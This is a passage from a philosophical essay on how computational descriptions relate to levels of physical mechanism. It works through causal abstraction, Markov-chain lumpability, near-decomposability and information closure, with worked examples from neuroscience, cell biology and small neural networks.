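Kersten objects that Kuokkanen's agreement about ranges makes computation depend on a choice. But Kersten's proposal also involves assigning digits to physical states, so the two views are closer than they look. When we call 4.7 volts a one, we group it with 3.1 volts and apart from 0.2 volts, and we give the group a name. We don't choose the grouping, because later gates respond to 3.1 and 4.7 volts in the same way. The grouping also omits a difference between the two voltages that has no effect on those gates. Only the name is a convention. An account of whether a circuit computes needs the grouping but not the names. The choice of names belongs to the separate question of which function the circuit computes, which Kersten also sets aside.

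### One hierarchy or two

We now have two ways to describe every level of the adder, and it isn't clear how they fit together. Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir, in *Integrating computation into the mechanistic hierarchy in the cognitive and neural sciences*, point out that a mechanistic explanation goes from a whole to its parts, whereas implementation is a mapping from computational states to physical ones. Suppose voltages from 0 to 5 implement the digit 0, and voltages from 5 to 10 the digit 1. The voltages are not parts of the digits, so if explaining a gate mechanistically means describing the parts of what it does, the voltages don't seem to explain how it handles digits.

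Their main example comes from research on how animals learn from rewards. In a simple model called Q-learning, an animal that repeatedly chooses between actions keeps an estimate *V* of what each one is worth. After receiving a reward *R*, it computes a prediction error and adjusts the estimate for the action it chose:

- error = *R* − *V*
- new *V* = *V* + *α* × error

The learning rate *α* determines how much a single result counts. If an action has an estimated value of 4 and yields 10, the error is 6, and with *α* at 0.1 the new estimate is 4.6. The animal then chooses again, usually but not always taking the better action. The probability of choosing action *i* is

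*P*(*i*) = e^(*βV*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*βV*ⱼ)

With *β* at 1 and estimates of 4.6 and 4, it picks the better action about 65 per cent of the time. The occasional worse choice is useful because it might otherwise never retry an action whose initial estimate was too low.

This model is hierarchical. Learning divides into revising estimates and choosing actions, and revising estimates includes computing the error. Researchers have also proposed a hierarchy of brain structures that carries out these steps. Some dopamine-releasing neurons in the midbrain seem to signal the error, neurons in the striatum seem to represent the values, and the pallidum may select the action.

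Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir describe two ways to relate the computational and physical hierarchies. The first combines them, so that each level contains both computational and physical properties. But if the computational properties are only a partial description of the physical ones, they become redundant once we know the physics, and if they are something more, we still have to explain how the two are related. The second keeps the hierarchies separate and connects them by implementation. This makes it easy to see how a brain and a computer could run the same model. But according to Kersten, computational explanation may then turn into functional analysis, which breaks a task into subtasks without identifying the physical parts that perform them.

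Kuokkanen doesn't think that a single hierarchy makes computational descriptions redundant. People have reasons to use them besides ignorance of the physics, and one description can fit several physical systems. The more serious problem is that if we need a mapping to get from currents to 0s and 1s, the supposedly single hierarchy looks like two. Fuentes calls the choice between one hierarchy and two a false dilemma. From a wiring diagram of a simple adder, we can work out which logic gates it contains, but from the gates we can't work out whether the circuit uses transistors or vacuum tubes. So the computational hierarchy is neither identical to the physical one nor wholly separate from it, because it consists of what the different circuits have in common.

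Elber-Dorozko and Shagrir allow that computational and physical levels might not match, and that physical properties at several levels might implement computational properties at a single level. This possibility matters more to the question of omitted computations than the number of hierarchies does. In the learning model, for instance, *V* might correspond to the firing of many neurons, while *α* depends on molecules at their synapses. A researcher who recorded only firing could then treat *α* as a fixed number and miss whatever determines it.

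### A rule that mentions two levels

An inter-level computation is a process whose rule we can state only with variables from more than one level of mechanism. If we can also state the rule with variables from a single level, the process does not count.

Normalisation, which scales down a neuron's response by the activity of a group, seems to be an example. In a simple version, the response of neuron *i* is

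*R*ᵢ = *D*ᵢ / (*s* + *T*)

where *D*ᵢ is the neuron's own input, *T* is the total input to the group, and *s* is a constant. If the group includes the neuron, the rule mentions both a component and the whole it belongs to. But *T* is just the sum of every neuron's input, so we can replace it with *D*₁ + *D*₂ + … and state the rule entirely at the level of neurons. We can do this whenever the states of the components fix the state of the whole. On the strictest reading, then, a complete description at a low enough level would leave no inter-level computations at all.

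It is more useful to call a computation inter-level if a version confined to the higher level is inaccurate and a version confined to the lower level is not medium-independent, meaning that its rule does not ignore the material. Sometimes the lower-level version of a rule is another computational rule, as it is for normalisation. In other cases, we would have to replace a variable such as the size of a structure with the positions and chemical attractions of its molecules, and the resulting rule would depend on the material.

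### The exclusion argument

The mechanistic account might seem to exclude such processes before anyone has looked for them. The following argument is a reconstruction from ideas that mechanists accept, but none of the authors discussed here states it in this form.

1. A mechanistic explanation cites the operations of components at the levels of a chosen mechanism.
2. The chosen phenomenon fixes those levels.
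3. A process whose rule needs variables from several levels is not the operation of any single component.
4. So if an explanation leaves such a process out, this is because of the choice of framework and not because of a finding.

Premise 1 is too narrow. Mechanists also cite organisation, and a rule that relates a whole to its components could be a fact about how the components are organised. Mechanists also don't have to describe one level at a time. A description of maze learning can mention both the hippocampus and its synapses. But many computational models use variables from a single level for convenience, and the premise holds for these models.

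Premise 2 is partly right. The phenomenon determines which things are relevant, and so which are components, but investigators still decide how far down to go and, as the Game of Life shows, what kind of component to look for. The premise also confuses fixing the levels with knowing what they are. If an unexpected process affects how a rat learns a maze, that process was relevant to explaining the learning before anyone knew about it. An experimenter could discover it by blocking it, and that finding would bring it into the explanation, contrary to the argument's conclusion.

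Premise 3 seems true of a given division into components, but we can divide the system differently. Suppose a rule involves two neighbouring components, X2 and X3. We could treat the pair as one larger component, X5, and the process would then be something that X5 does. Kuokkanen discusses this move in reply to a reviewer and insists on being clear about what X5 is. If it is only a label for the pair, we shouldn't explain it as a mechanism. If it is a real mechanism, it should replace X2 and X3, which move down a level. Kuokkanen also doesn't object to a hierarchy that branches, with different decompositions for different descriptions.

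Redrawing component boundaries works well when the rule relates neighbouring components. It is less helpful when the rule relates a whole to its own component, because any new component that includes both is the whole again. We can correctly call the process an operation of the whole, but that doesn't explain how the whole performs it. In a system where nearly everything affects everything else, we might have to keep enlarging the new component until it was the entire system, and we could then no longer divide the system into parts.

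The argument therefore fails against the mechanistic framework in general, since the framework permits several levels, new components and unexpected findings. The argument still shows that researchers who choose their variables before investigating, and take them all from one level, can't use the resulting model's success as evidence that no inter-level process exists, because the model had no variables that could represent one.

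### Droplets inside cells

Phase separation, the process by which oil separates from vinegar, is a concrete case of something like computing without separate modules. Many proteins in cells stay dissolved when they are scarce but gather into droplets when their concentration passes a threshold. In the simplest mixture, with one such protein, let *c* be its overall concentration, *c*ₛ the threshold and *c*_d the concentration inside the droplets. The fraction of the volume that droplets occupy is

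*φ* = 0 if *c* ≤ *c*ₛ
*φ* = (*c* − *c*ₛ) / (*c*_d − *c*ₛ) if *c*ₛ < *c* < *c*_d

If droplets form in a mixture above a threshold concentration of 10 units, and the concentration inside them is 510 units, then an overall concentration of 5 produces no droplets, 35 produces droplets that fill 5 per cent of the volume, and 60 produces droplets that fill 10 per cent. The concentration outside the droplets rises to 10 and stays there. The mixture compares its input, the overall concentration, with the threshold and subtracts the threshold from it. It also produces a second output, the concentration outside the droplets, which has a ceiling. Where two proteins condense only by binding to each other, droplets form only if there is enough of both. This is roughly what an AND gate does, although a large excess of one protein can dissolve the droplets again.

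No part of the mixture makes the comparison or stores the threshold, which depends on how strongly the molecules attract one another and on conditions such as temperature and salt. The mixture has no components that each perform one step, as a gate does. But Piccinini's account doesn't exclude the process. The process follows a rule defined only in terms of concentrations and a threshold, so it is plausibly medium-independent, and if a cell benefits from the response, the process also has a function. The mixture would then be a primitive computing component made of molecules that do not themselves compute.

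The process has no modules, but it is still not an inter-level computation, because *c* and *φ* both describe the mixture as a whole.

If we add feedback, the rule for how a protein changes can involve two levels, a component and a whole. Some enzymes attach phosphate groups to the proteins in droplets, which can weaken the attraction between the proteins and dissolve the droplets. If such an enzyme works only inside droplets, a protein's chance of changing depends on its own state, such as which of its sites already carry phosphate, and on the droplets, which consist partly of that protein.

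Whether it has to do so depends on the details. If each protein has just one site, we can let *m* be the proportion of modified proteins and write

d*m*/d*t* = *kφ*(1 − *m*) − *rm*

where *k* and *r* are the rates at which enzymes add and remove phosphate. Since *φ* now depends on *c* and *m*, every variable again belongs to the mixture, and we have returned to one level by averaging. If the proteins have several sites and the order of the changes matters, two mixtures with the same *m* could behave differently. We would then need to keep track of more than the average. If no manageable set of totals were enough, the process would be a good candidate for an inter-level computation.

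### The claim that brains have no separable scales

The neuroscientists Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru think that brains compute in this entangled way throughout. They write about consciousness, but their claim about computation can be considered separately. In *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, Milinkovic writes that biological computation combines discrete events with continuous change, takes a form that depends on the brain's limited energy supply, and is "scale-inseparable". The last term means that causes run through ion channels, dendrites, circuits and whole-brain activity together, with no boundary between an algorithm and the matter that carries it out, so changing the implementation changes the computation.

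Milinkovic and Aru contrast the brain with a digital computer in *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*. A processor's instruction set, the list of basic commands it accepts, lets the same program run on different circuits, so we can follow the program's steps without knowing anything about transistors. They argue that such insulated layers would use too much energy in a brain, and that evolution instead reused the same materials for processes at several scales, so that no scale is privileged.

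Some of the evidence concerns individual cells. Certain neurons never fire pulses, and their voltage rises and falls smoothly instead. Many pulsing neurons can feed into one of these, which blends their signals into a continuous one. Research from the 1990s found that continuous signals can carry more bits per second than trains of pulses. Dendrites respond to the order in which signals arrive, and can produce local pulses that travel both towards and away from the cell body. Electric fields also alter how readily neighbouring neurons fire.

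These findings are good evidence against treating every neuron as a simple switch, but they don't show that scales are inseparable. We could give each neuron more variables, or describe its dendrites as computing components, and the result might be an ordinary hierarchy with more levels. Sensitivity to order isn't an obstacle either, because rules in Piccinini's sense can include internal states that record what came before.

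Milinkovic and Aru also cite whole-brain measurements, which bear on the claim more directly. These use dynamical independence, which Milinkovic, Barnett and colleagues (2025) studied in a simulated five-node network in *Capturing the emergent dynamical structure in biophysical neural models*. The method summarises detailed activity, *X*, with a few large-scale variables, *Y*, and tests whether *X* helps to predict what *Y* does next. The transfer entropy from *X* to *Y* is the information that the past of *X* gives about the next value of *Y* when we already know the past of *Y*. If it is zero, *Y* is dynamically independent of *X*, and we can predict *Y* equally well from its own past alone. The higher it is, the more *Y* depends on *X*.

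Milinkovic reports that in recordings from people, scales were more closely tied to each other during wakefulness than during deep sleep, REM sleep, or anaesthesia with propofol or xenon. The lightest stage of sleep resembled wakefulness. Unlike propofol and xenon, ketamine sometimes preserved or even increased the connection between scales.

The results suggest that separability is a matter of degree and varies with the state of the brain and the frequency of the activity. This is hard to reconcile with a flat claim that brain computation cannot be separated by scale. Also, details that improve a forecast of large-scale activity do not necessarily affect the computation. They may only affect features of the activity that no later process responds to. In the adder, knowing the exact voltages at one moment helps to predict the exact voltages at the next, but small differences in voltage do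 not change the sum.

The claim that changing the implementation changes the computation has a similar weakness. Some changes to any computer alter what it computes, such as cutting a carry wire in an adder. But if computation were inseparable from implementation, nearly every change would alter it, and brains seem to tolerate many changes. Monaco and Hwang (2022) cite evidence in *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* that synapses constantly fluctuate in size, strength and reliability, while the groups of neurons they connect remain fairly stable.

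*Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, repeats the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau's question of why computation should be inseparable from brain tissue for consciousness when it is not for other functions, such as controlling movement. The question is stronger if we set consciousness aside, because a claim about brain tissue in general should hold for movement too. Yet neuroscientists describe part of the system that moves the eyes as an integrator, which turns an eye-velocity signal into an eye-position signal, without mentioning ion channels. Milinkovic and Aru could answer that this description covers what the circuit achieves and not how the tissue achieves it. That may be so, but then only the explanation depends on the tissue, and the computation can still be separated from it.

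Their claim also seems to mix Marr's levels with levels of mechanism. An instruction set separates a procedure from its hardware, but ion channels, dendrites and circuits are related as parts and wholes. A rule could involve variables from all three and still be medium-independent, if some other material could supply the same variables in the same relations. Milinkovic accepts that new materials might support this kind of computation if they have the right physical organisation. On that view, the computation depends on a very demanding kind of organisation, and a general argument against separating computation from material would wrongly rule out new materials that have it.

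### A base layer

Monaco and Hwang suggest that physical details below some middle level of organisation do not affect the sequence of computational states. They call this level the base layer, by analogy with the transistors of a chip, whose electronic states are its lowest computational states. Piccinini identifies computing components by whether they perform an operation, so he would place the lowest ones one level higher, at the logic gates.

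On one view, the base layer of the computations behind perception and thought lies above single neurons, in cell assemblies. These are patterns of activity that sustain themselves by circulating through loops of connected cells. If this view is right, the details of dendrites, ion channels and cell metabolism would ideally make no difference to how computational states unfold, although the assemblies could not exist without them.

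They choose this level by asking what the base layer would have to do. It must extend across the brain and support feedback control, comparing what the animal perceives with its goals. It must regulate information from the body and the outside world. It must also have discrete states that can change over periods from about 10 milliseconds, the time a signal takes to go round a local circuit, to the second or two of deliberate thought. They doubt that single neurons could meet these conditions.

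An experiment on the rat hippocampus gives good evidence that groups of neurons have distinct states that can switch as a unit. Activity there rises and falls between 5 and 12 times a second, in what neuroscientists call the theta rhythm. When experimenters abruptly changed the lighting that a rat used to identify its surroundings, its neurons flickered between two maps, expressing one or the other in each cycle until they settled on the new one. Because the experimenters changed the lights and not the ion channels, the result is not evidence that lower-level details have no influence on which map comes next.

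In 1999, Anthony Bell considered groups of neurons as the computing layer and rejected the idea. He thought coordination within a group mainly averages out the noise of individual cells, and concluded that we should look for computation at lower levels, even down to quantum effects. Monaco and Hwang reply that groups do much more than reduce noise. Their examples support this, but a group can do much more and still be affected by what happens inside its neurons.

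To test for a base layer, an experimenter would have to hold the state of an assembly fixed, vary the details below it, and see whether the next state changed. Monaco and Hwang's hypothesis implies that it usually wouldn't, while Milinkovic and Aru's implies that it often would. Nobody can yet control a brain that precisely, and even a clear result would need interpreting. A drug that blocks ion channels changes what assemblies do, just as overheating changes what a chip does. But engineers treat temperature as a background condition that has to stay within limits for the transistors to work, not as one of the chip's computational variables. A defender of the base layer can treat ion channels the same way as long as they stay roughly constant while the assemblies change. If they vary from moment to moment, and an assembly's next state depends on that variation, they aren't background conditions,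 and the base layer must lie further down or not exist for that computation.

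## When a level can be dropped without error

Monaco and Hwang's hypothesis of a base layer implies that details below a certain level make no difference to what happens above it. Mathematicians and computer scientists have worked out what has to be true of a system for this to hold, and how wrong a coarser description will be if it doesn't.

### Strong links inside parts and weak links between them

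Herbert Simon called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact weakly with one another while the pieces inside each part interact strongly. One of his examples was a well-insulated building with thick walls between its rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If the building starts with hot and cold spots, the cubicles in a room soon reach the same temperature, but differences between rooms last much longer. We can therefore predict a cubicle's temperature over a few minutes with almost no information about the other rooms, and over a few days we need only one temperature for each room. The parts of such a system behave almost independently in the short run, and in the long run they affect one another only through averages or totals.

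Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, analyse a similar case, in which a walker moves at random around a network of tightly linked groups. Suppose there are two groups of ten nodes. Each node has links of strength 1 to the other nine nodes in its group, and links of strength 0.01 to the ten nodes in the other group. If the walker chooses each move in proportion to the strength of the links, the probability of crossing to the other group is

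(10 × 0.01) / (9 × 1 + 10 × 0.01) ≈ 0.011

The walker therefore crosses about once in 91 moves. Since this probability is the same at every node, we can predict which group the walker will be in next from the group it is in now, and knowing the exact node would not improve the prediction.

The prediction is exact because all the nodes in a group have the same links to the other group. The links between groups don't have to be weak. If they had a strength of 1, the walker would cross on more than half its moves, and knowing its group would still be enough. Suppose instead that the only link between the groups has a strength of 0.1 and joins a single gateway node in each. The probability of crossing is then 0.011 at a gateway and zero everywhere else. A description in terms of groups alone has to use the average, about 0.0011, which is wrong at every node.

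It is never wrong by more than 0.01, however, because the links between groups are weak, so crossing is always unlikely. The walker also moves around a group many times before leaving it, so over many thousands of moves the number of crossings will be close to what the average implies, though some error remains.

A small error can still matter in a system with thresholds. If a neuron is just below its firing threshold, a slight influence from another group can decide whether it fires. Near-decomposability therefore doesn't rule out inter-level computations. It even leads us to expect rules that mention two levels, since a cubicle's temperature depends on the individual temperatures of neighbouring cubicles and the average temperatures of other rooms. But we can replace each average with the individual temperatures, just as we could replace the total in the normalisation rule.

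### Merging states

A Markov chain is a process in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. Merging some of its states gives a coarser description, and there is an exact test for whether this loses anything. For any two states *x* and *x*′ that we merge, and for every group *G* in the coarser description, the total probability of moving into *G* must be the same:

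Σ *p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*y* | *x*′), summing over every state *y* in *G*

Mathematicians call a chain that passes this test strongly lumpable. If we merge *a* and *b* in a chain with three states *a*, *b* and *c*, the test reduces to the single condition *p*(*c* | *a*) = *p*(*c* | *b*), as Rosas and colleagues show.

Suppose *a* and *b* each move to *c* with probability 0.2. The merged state then also moves to *c* with probability 0.2. It doesn't matter how often *a* turns into *b* or *b* into *a*, because the coarser description doesn't distinguish them. Knowing which of the two states the system is in wouldn't help us predict when it will reach *c*, so merging them doesn't make that prediction any worse.

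Now suppose *a* moves to *c* with probability 0.1 and *b* with probability 0.5. If the system is equally likely to be in either, the merged description gives the average:

½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.3

This is too high by 0.2 when the system is in *a* and too low by 0.2 when it is in *b*. We can also measure the loss in bits. The uncertainty about an event of probability *p* is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

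Someone who knows only that the system is in the merged state has an uncertainty of *H*(0.3), or about 0.881 bits, about whether it will move to *c*. Someone who knows the exact state has an average uncertainty of

½ *H*(0.1) + ½ *H*(0.5) ≈ ½ (0.469 + 1) ≈ 0.734 bits

The difference, about 0.147 bits for each step from the merged state, is the average information about the next step that we lose by not distinguishing *a* from *b*.

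Merging *a* and *b* can also make the probability of the next move depend on the system's history. Suppose the system never moves between *a* and *b*. The longer it stays in the merged state, the more likely it is to be in *a*, which it leaves less often than *b*. The probability of moving to *c* is 0.30 at first, falls to 0.24 after one step without a move and 0.19 after two, and approaches 0.1. The process seems to have memory, though it had none before the merge, because the time spent in the merged state is evidence of whether the system is in *a* or *b*.

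Rosas and colleagues point out that most ways of merging states fail the test. One that passes, in a simple model of a gas in two connected chambers, is to merge all states with the same number of molecules on the left. At each step we pick a molecule at random and, with probability *q*, move it to the other chamber. If 30 of the 40 molecules are on the left, the chance that the left chamber loses one is *q* × 30/40, whichever 30 they are. There are more than a trillion arrangements of the molecules but only 41 possible counts, and the current count is all we need to predict the next one. This works because the molecules are interchangeable. If some moved more readily than others, the count would no longer be enough.

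When a merger passes the test, the rule for the merged states needs no lower-level variables, so we can predict those states without any inter-level computation. A failed merger may mean that we need an inter-level rule, but it may also mean that we merged the wrong states. In the three-state example, we can state an accurate rule at a single level if we keep *a* and *b* separate.

### Translating before or after an intervention

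The merging test concerns how a system behaves without intervention, but mechanists also want to know how it would respond to one. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) describes mechanistic models as connecting different levels of abstraction. The theory of causal abstraction gives a precise test of such a connection.

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues proposed the basic definition in 2017, under the name "exact transformation". It involves a detailed model *L*, a coarser model *H*, and two translations. One translation, τ, turns states of *L* into states of *H*, and the other, ω, turns interventions on *L* into interventions on *H*. For every intervention *i* that we allow on *L*,

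τ(result of *i* in *L*) = result of ω(*i*) in *H*

Intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then carrying it out in the coarser model. If either model involves chance, the two routes must lead to the same probabilities.

The adder with a cut carry wire passes this test for 6 plus 3. We get 5 if we follow the voltages and then read the output as digits, and we also get 5 if we set the carry to 0 in the arithmetic description and do the sum.

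Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that this definition is too permissive, because a convenient choice of probabilities or of ω can hide a difference between two models. They therefore derive ω from τ. A low-level intervention has a high-level counterpart only if τ maps the states it allows to exactly the states that some high-level intervention allows.

One of their examples is a vote by 99 people in three groups of 33. A campaign can run either or both of two advertisements, and members of a group respond to them with the same probabilities. A coarser model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group, and it correctly gives the effects of running each advertisement. But suppose someone forces the third voter to vote yes. That group's total could then be anything from 1 to 33, so the intervention doesn't correspond to setting the total to any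 one number. The coarser model is an abstraction of the detailed one only if we leave out such interventions.

Combining variables can also fail when every intervention seems to have a counterpart. Suppose two neurons drive a group of others, and we want to describe the pair and the group by their average activity. Beckers and Halpern give a condition for cases where the effects add up, which is that each driving neuron must have the same total effect on the group. If one unit of activity in the first neuron adds three units to the group's total and one unit in the second adds one, then "raise the average input by one" is ambiguous. Adding two units to either neuron would do it, but the group's total would rise by six if the units went to the first neuron and by two if they went to the second.

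In a common type of abstraction, each high-level variable corresponds to its own set of low-level variables. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that any abstraction of this type can be built from three operations: ignoring some variables, combining others into one, and treating different values of a variable as the same. Combining the variables of a mechanism's components is close to what Kuokkanen calls vertical abstraction. Treating values as the same, as when we read both 3.1 and 4.7 volts as a 1, is a kind of horizontal abstraction.

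An example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues shows why a coarser model has to match the effects of interventions as well as ordinary behaviour. A small network finds the larger of two positive numbers, *x* and *y*. One inner unit holds *x* − *y* and another holds *y* − *x*, except that each holds zero if its result would be negative. A third holds *x* + *y*, and the output is half the sum of all three. For 7 and 4, the units hold 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. The researchers translate the first two units into one variable that records which number is larger, and their coarser model then picks that number. It gives the right answer for every pair of inputs.

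But suppose we enter 4 and 7 and force the first two units into the state they had for 7 and 4. According to the coarser model, the network should now treat the first number as larger and output 4. It actually outputs 7, because changing the units' values from 0 and 3 to 3 and 0 doesn't change their sum. So the coarser model fails the test, although they present it as an abstraction of the network. The rest of the network uses only the sum of the first two units, which is how far apart the numbers are, and doesn't depend on which number is larger.

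When a coarser model does pass, it gets its own variables right under the allowed interventions, whatever processes it omits, including inter-level computations. But we can't infer anything from this about the variables it leaves out. If a model of the vote records only who won, an inter-level process could affect the margin without causing any error.

### A network that compares two pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example in which we can check every step. It is based on a task psychologists use to study abstract thought. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike. They are alike if the objects match in both pairs or in neither.

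A circuit can do this with three gates, each of which outputs 1 if its two inputs are the same and 0 if they differ. Gate *B*₁ compares the first two inputs, *B*₂ compares the other two, and *C* compares the outputs of *B*₁ and *B*₂. Geiger, Harding and Icard also describe a neural network with four inputs, two rows of four inner units, and one output. Each unit multiplies each of its inputs by a fixed number, called a weight, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero.

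We can follow the network in three steps.

1. In the first row, one unit computes the first input minus the second, and another computes the second minus the first. At most one of these is positive, so together they give the size of the difference, *d*₁. The other two units do the same for the second pair, which gives *d*₂.
2. In the second row, two units together compute the size of the difference between *d*₁ and *d*₂. The remaining two pass on *d*₁ and *d*₂ themselves.
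3. The output is |*d*₁ − *d*₂| − 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂), or zero if this is negative. An output of zero means that the pairs are alike, and a positive output means that they are not.

The paper prints the last two weights as +0.99, but the example works only if they are −0.99. With +0.99, two mismatched pairs would give an output of 1.98, so the network would classify the pairs as not alike. *Causal Abstraction* also subtracts these terms in its formula for a larger version of the network.

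To translate the network into the circuit, we match the inputs one to one and ignore the second row of units. *B*₁ is 1 if the first two units in the first row are equal, *B*₂ is 1 if the other two are equal, and *C* is 1 if the output is zero. The first three rows of the table cover the cases in which every input is 0 or 1, counting cases that differ only by swapping the two pairs as the same.

| *d*₁ | *d*₂ | Difference between *d*₁ and *d*₂ | 0.99(*d*₁ + *d*₂) | Network's output | Network's answer | Circuit's answer |
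|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Alike | Alike |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.98 | 0 | Alike | Alike |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Not alike | Not alike |
| 200 | 1 | 199 | 198.99 | 0.01 | Not alike | Alike |

The network and circuit also agree under interventions. Suppose both pairs match, so the answer is "alike". We then set the first two units to 1 and 0, as if the first pair had been 1 and 0. The network's output rises to 0.01, which means "not alike". In the circuit, this intervention sets *B*₁ to 0 and leaves *B*₂ at 1, so *C* becomes 0, which also means "not alike".

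The last row of the table shows where the circuit description fails. If the first pair differs by 200 and the second by 1, both pairs are mismatched, so a circuit that compared numbers in the same way would classify them as alike. The network outputs 0.01, which is the opposite answer. When both pairs are mismatched, the network is right only if the larger difference is no more than 199 times the smaller. Small inputs can therefore cause the same failure, as when the differences are 1 and 0.004.

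Strictly speaking, this doesn't refute the original claim, because the circuit takes only zeros and ones and the translation doesn't apply to an input of 200. The description is exact for zeros and ones, but someone who had watched the network only on those inputs might wrongly assume that it compares any two pairs of numbers.

Some interventions cause the same kind of problem even with ordinary inputs. Suppose both pairs match and we force the first two units to 1. They are equal, so under the translation the first pair matches, and the circuit's answer is "alike". But the network now computes as if *d*₁ were 2, and its output of 0.02 means "not alike". Geiger, Harding and Icard consider only interventions that put units into states some input would produce, which excludes this one because no input puts both units at 1.

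This restriction resembles the matching condition in Craver and colleagues' test for components. That condition requires a part to do the same kind of thing when we stimulate it as it does normally. Both rules prevent an artificial experiment from discrediting a good description of normal operation. But an experimenter who doesn't know which states are normal may struggle to tell whether a mismatch comes from the experiment or from a process the description omits.

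### How wrong an approximate description is

An exact abstraction has to be right about every allowed intervention, so a single mismatch is enough for it to fail. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects that this makes it difficult to reason about partial or imperfect explanations. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, had already proposed a way to measure how far a coarser model falls short. We choose a measure of distance between high-level states, follow both routes for each intervention and set of background conditions, and take the largest distance between the results:

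error = max *d*(τ(result of *i* in *L*), result of ω(*i*) in *H*)

If the error is at most α, the coarser model is an approximate abstraction to within α. When the error is zero, this is the same as the exact definition.

One example is El Niño, a periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. A detailed model contains wind speeds and sea temperatures at many locations. In 2016, Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues found a way to sort the wind and temperature patterns into a few kinds each, with one kind of temperature pattern corresponding to El Niño. Knowing the kind of wind pattern helps predict the kind of temperature pattern. But winds of the same kind don't all have exactly the same effect, so the predictions are approximate. The ideal gas law is also approximate for real gases.

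The largest error is a strict standard. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues allow others, such as the average error, which also requires a probability for each intervention. They compare ordinary addition with a model that handles only multiples of ten. If we round each number down to a multiple of ten before adding, 27 plus 35 becomes 20 plus 30, which gives 50. If we add first and then round down, we get 60. The two results differ by 10 whenever the last digits add up to ten or more, because the coarser model misses the carry. This happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, and the results agree for the rest. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5 and the largest is 10.

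The choice of standard matters more for the three-gate network. Suppose both pairs are mismatched, and each difference is a whole number from 1 to 1,000, with every combination equally likely. The circuit gives the wrong answer when the larger difference is more than 199 times the smaller, which happens in 4,030 of the million combinations. If we count a wrong answer as an error of 1, the average error is about 0.004, but the largest is 1. If no difference is greater than 199, both errors are zero. How well the circuit describes the network therefore depends on the inputs we expect and on how much a rare mistake matters.

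We can also remove an error by complicating the coarser model. If a network wrongly classifies one pair as matching, a circuit with that exception built into one of its gates would describe the network exactly. But Geiger, Harding and Icard think the simpler circuit may explain more despite its error, for instance if the larger system tends to correct the network's mistake.

An approximate abstraction limits how much an omitted inter-level computation can matter, but how strong that limit is depends on how error is measured. If the largest error is small, nothing the model omits has a large effect on its variables under any allowed intervention. A small average error is weaker evidence, because an inter-level process that acted once in a thousand trials and reversed the outcome whenever it did would hardly change the average, even if those trials mattered most to the animal.

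### Levels that we can predict from themselves

Rosas and colleagues start from software. When a computer runs the instruction *c* = *a* + *b*, the value of *c* depends on the values of *a* and *b*, but not on the electrons in the computer's transistors. They ask when a natural system has a higher level that is similarly independent of lower-level details.

Let *X* be the detailed process and *Z* a coarser one that we get by translating each state of *X*. *Z* has information closure if

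*I*(past of *Z*; future of *Z*) = *I*(past of *X*; future of *Z*)

where *I* is the number of bits that one thing gives about another. This is the condition that Milinkovic and colleagues call dynamical independence: knowing the detailed past doesn't improve predictions from *Z*'s own past.

A process can have information closure even if it fails the merging test, because its own history may make up for the missing detail. Suppose a system cycles through *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* in that order. If we merge *a* and *b* into *A*, and *c* and *d* into *B*, the sequence becomes *A*, *A*, *B*, *B*, repeated. We can't predict the next state from *A* alone, since *a* leads to another *A* and *b* leads to *B*. But two *A*s in a row always lead to *B*, and an *A* that follows a *B* always leads to another *A*. So when a merger fails the test, we may need only a rule that uses earlier merged states, without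 adding detail from a lower level.

Strong interactions between the parts don't prevent closure either. Consider a ring of cells, each of which is on or off. A cell is on at the next step if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are on now, and off otherwise. Every cell depends heavily on its neighbours, but the total number of cells that are on always stays odd or always stays even, because each cell that is on counts towards exactly three cells at the next step. If we know whether the total is odd or even now, we can predict whether it will be odd or even at any later step without knowing anything else about the cells.

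Computational closure is a weaker condition than information closure for translations of this kind. Rosas and colleagues define it using ε-machines. To build the ε-machine of a process, we group together all the pasts that lead to the same predictions about its future. Each group is a state of the machine, and the machine moves between states as new events occur. It is the simplest machine that predicts the process as accurately as its whole past allows. *Z* has computational closure if we can obtain its ε-machine by merging states in the ε-machine of *X*.

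One of their examples shows that computational closure is not enough to let us predict a level fully from itself. There are four equally likely states. States 1 and 3 each lead to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and states 2 and 4 each lead to 3 or 4 with equal probability. If we merge 1 with 2 into *A*, and 3 with 4 into *B*, the sequence of *A*s and *B*s looks like a series of fair coin tosses, so its past doesn't help us predict the next letter. Its machine therefore has only one state, which we can obtain by merging all the states of the detailed machine, so the coarser process has computational closure. But the detailed state determines the next letter, because 1 and 3 always lead to *A* while 2 and 4 always lead to *B*, so the coarser description loses one bit of information about the next letter at each step.

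Computational closure allows a lower-level distinction to completely determine what happens next at the higher level, but information closure does not. Rosas and colleagues call the higher level, *Z*, causally closed when its past lets us make every distinction in the lower level, *X*, that matters for the future of *Z*. They prove that this is equivalent to information closure, but warn that the result guarantees what would happen under interventions only if we have observed the whole system. If an unobserved factor affects both levels, we may have found good predictors that are not causes.

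Computational closure still helps to show which closed levels compute something different. Pure noise has information closure, since nothing in the past helps to predict it, but its machine has only one state. If a system contains two exact copies of a process, both are closed but have the same machine, so Rosas and colleagues count them as one computation. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across several sciences, questions how these forms of closure relate to the older idea that something new appears at a higher level.

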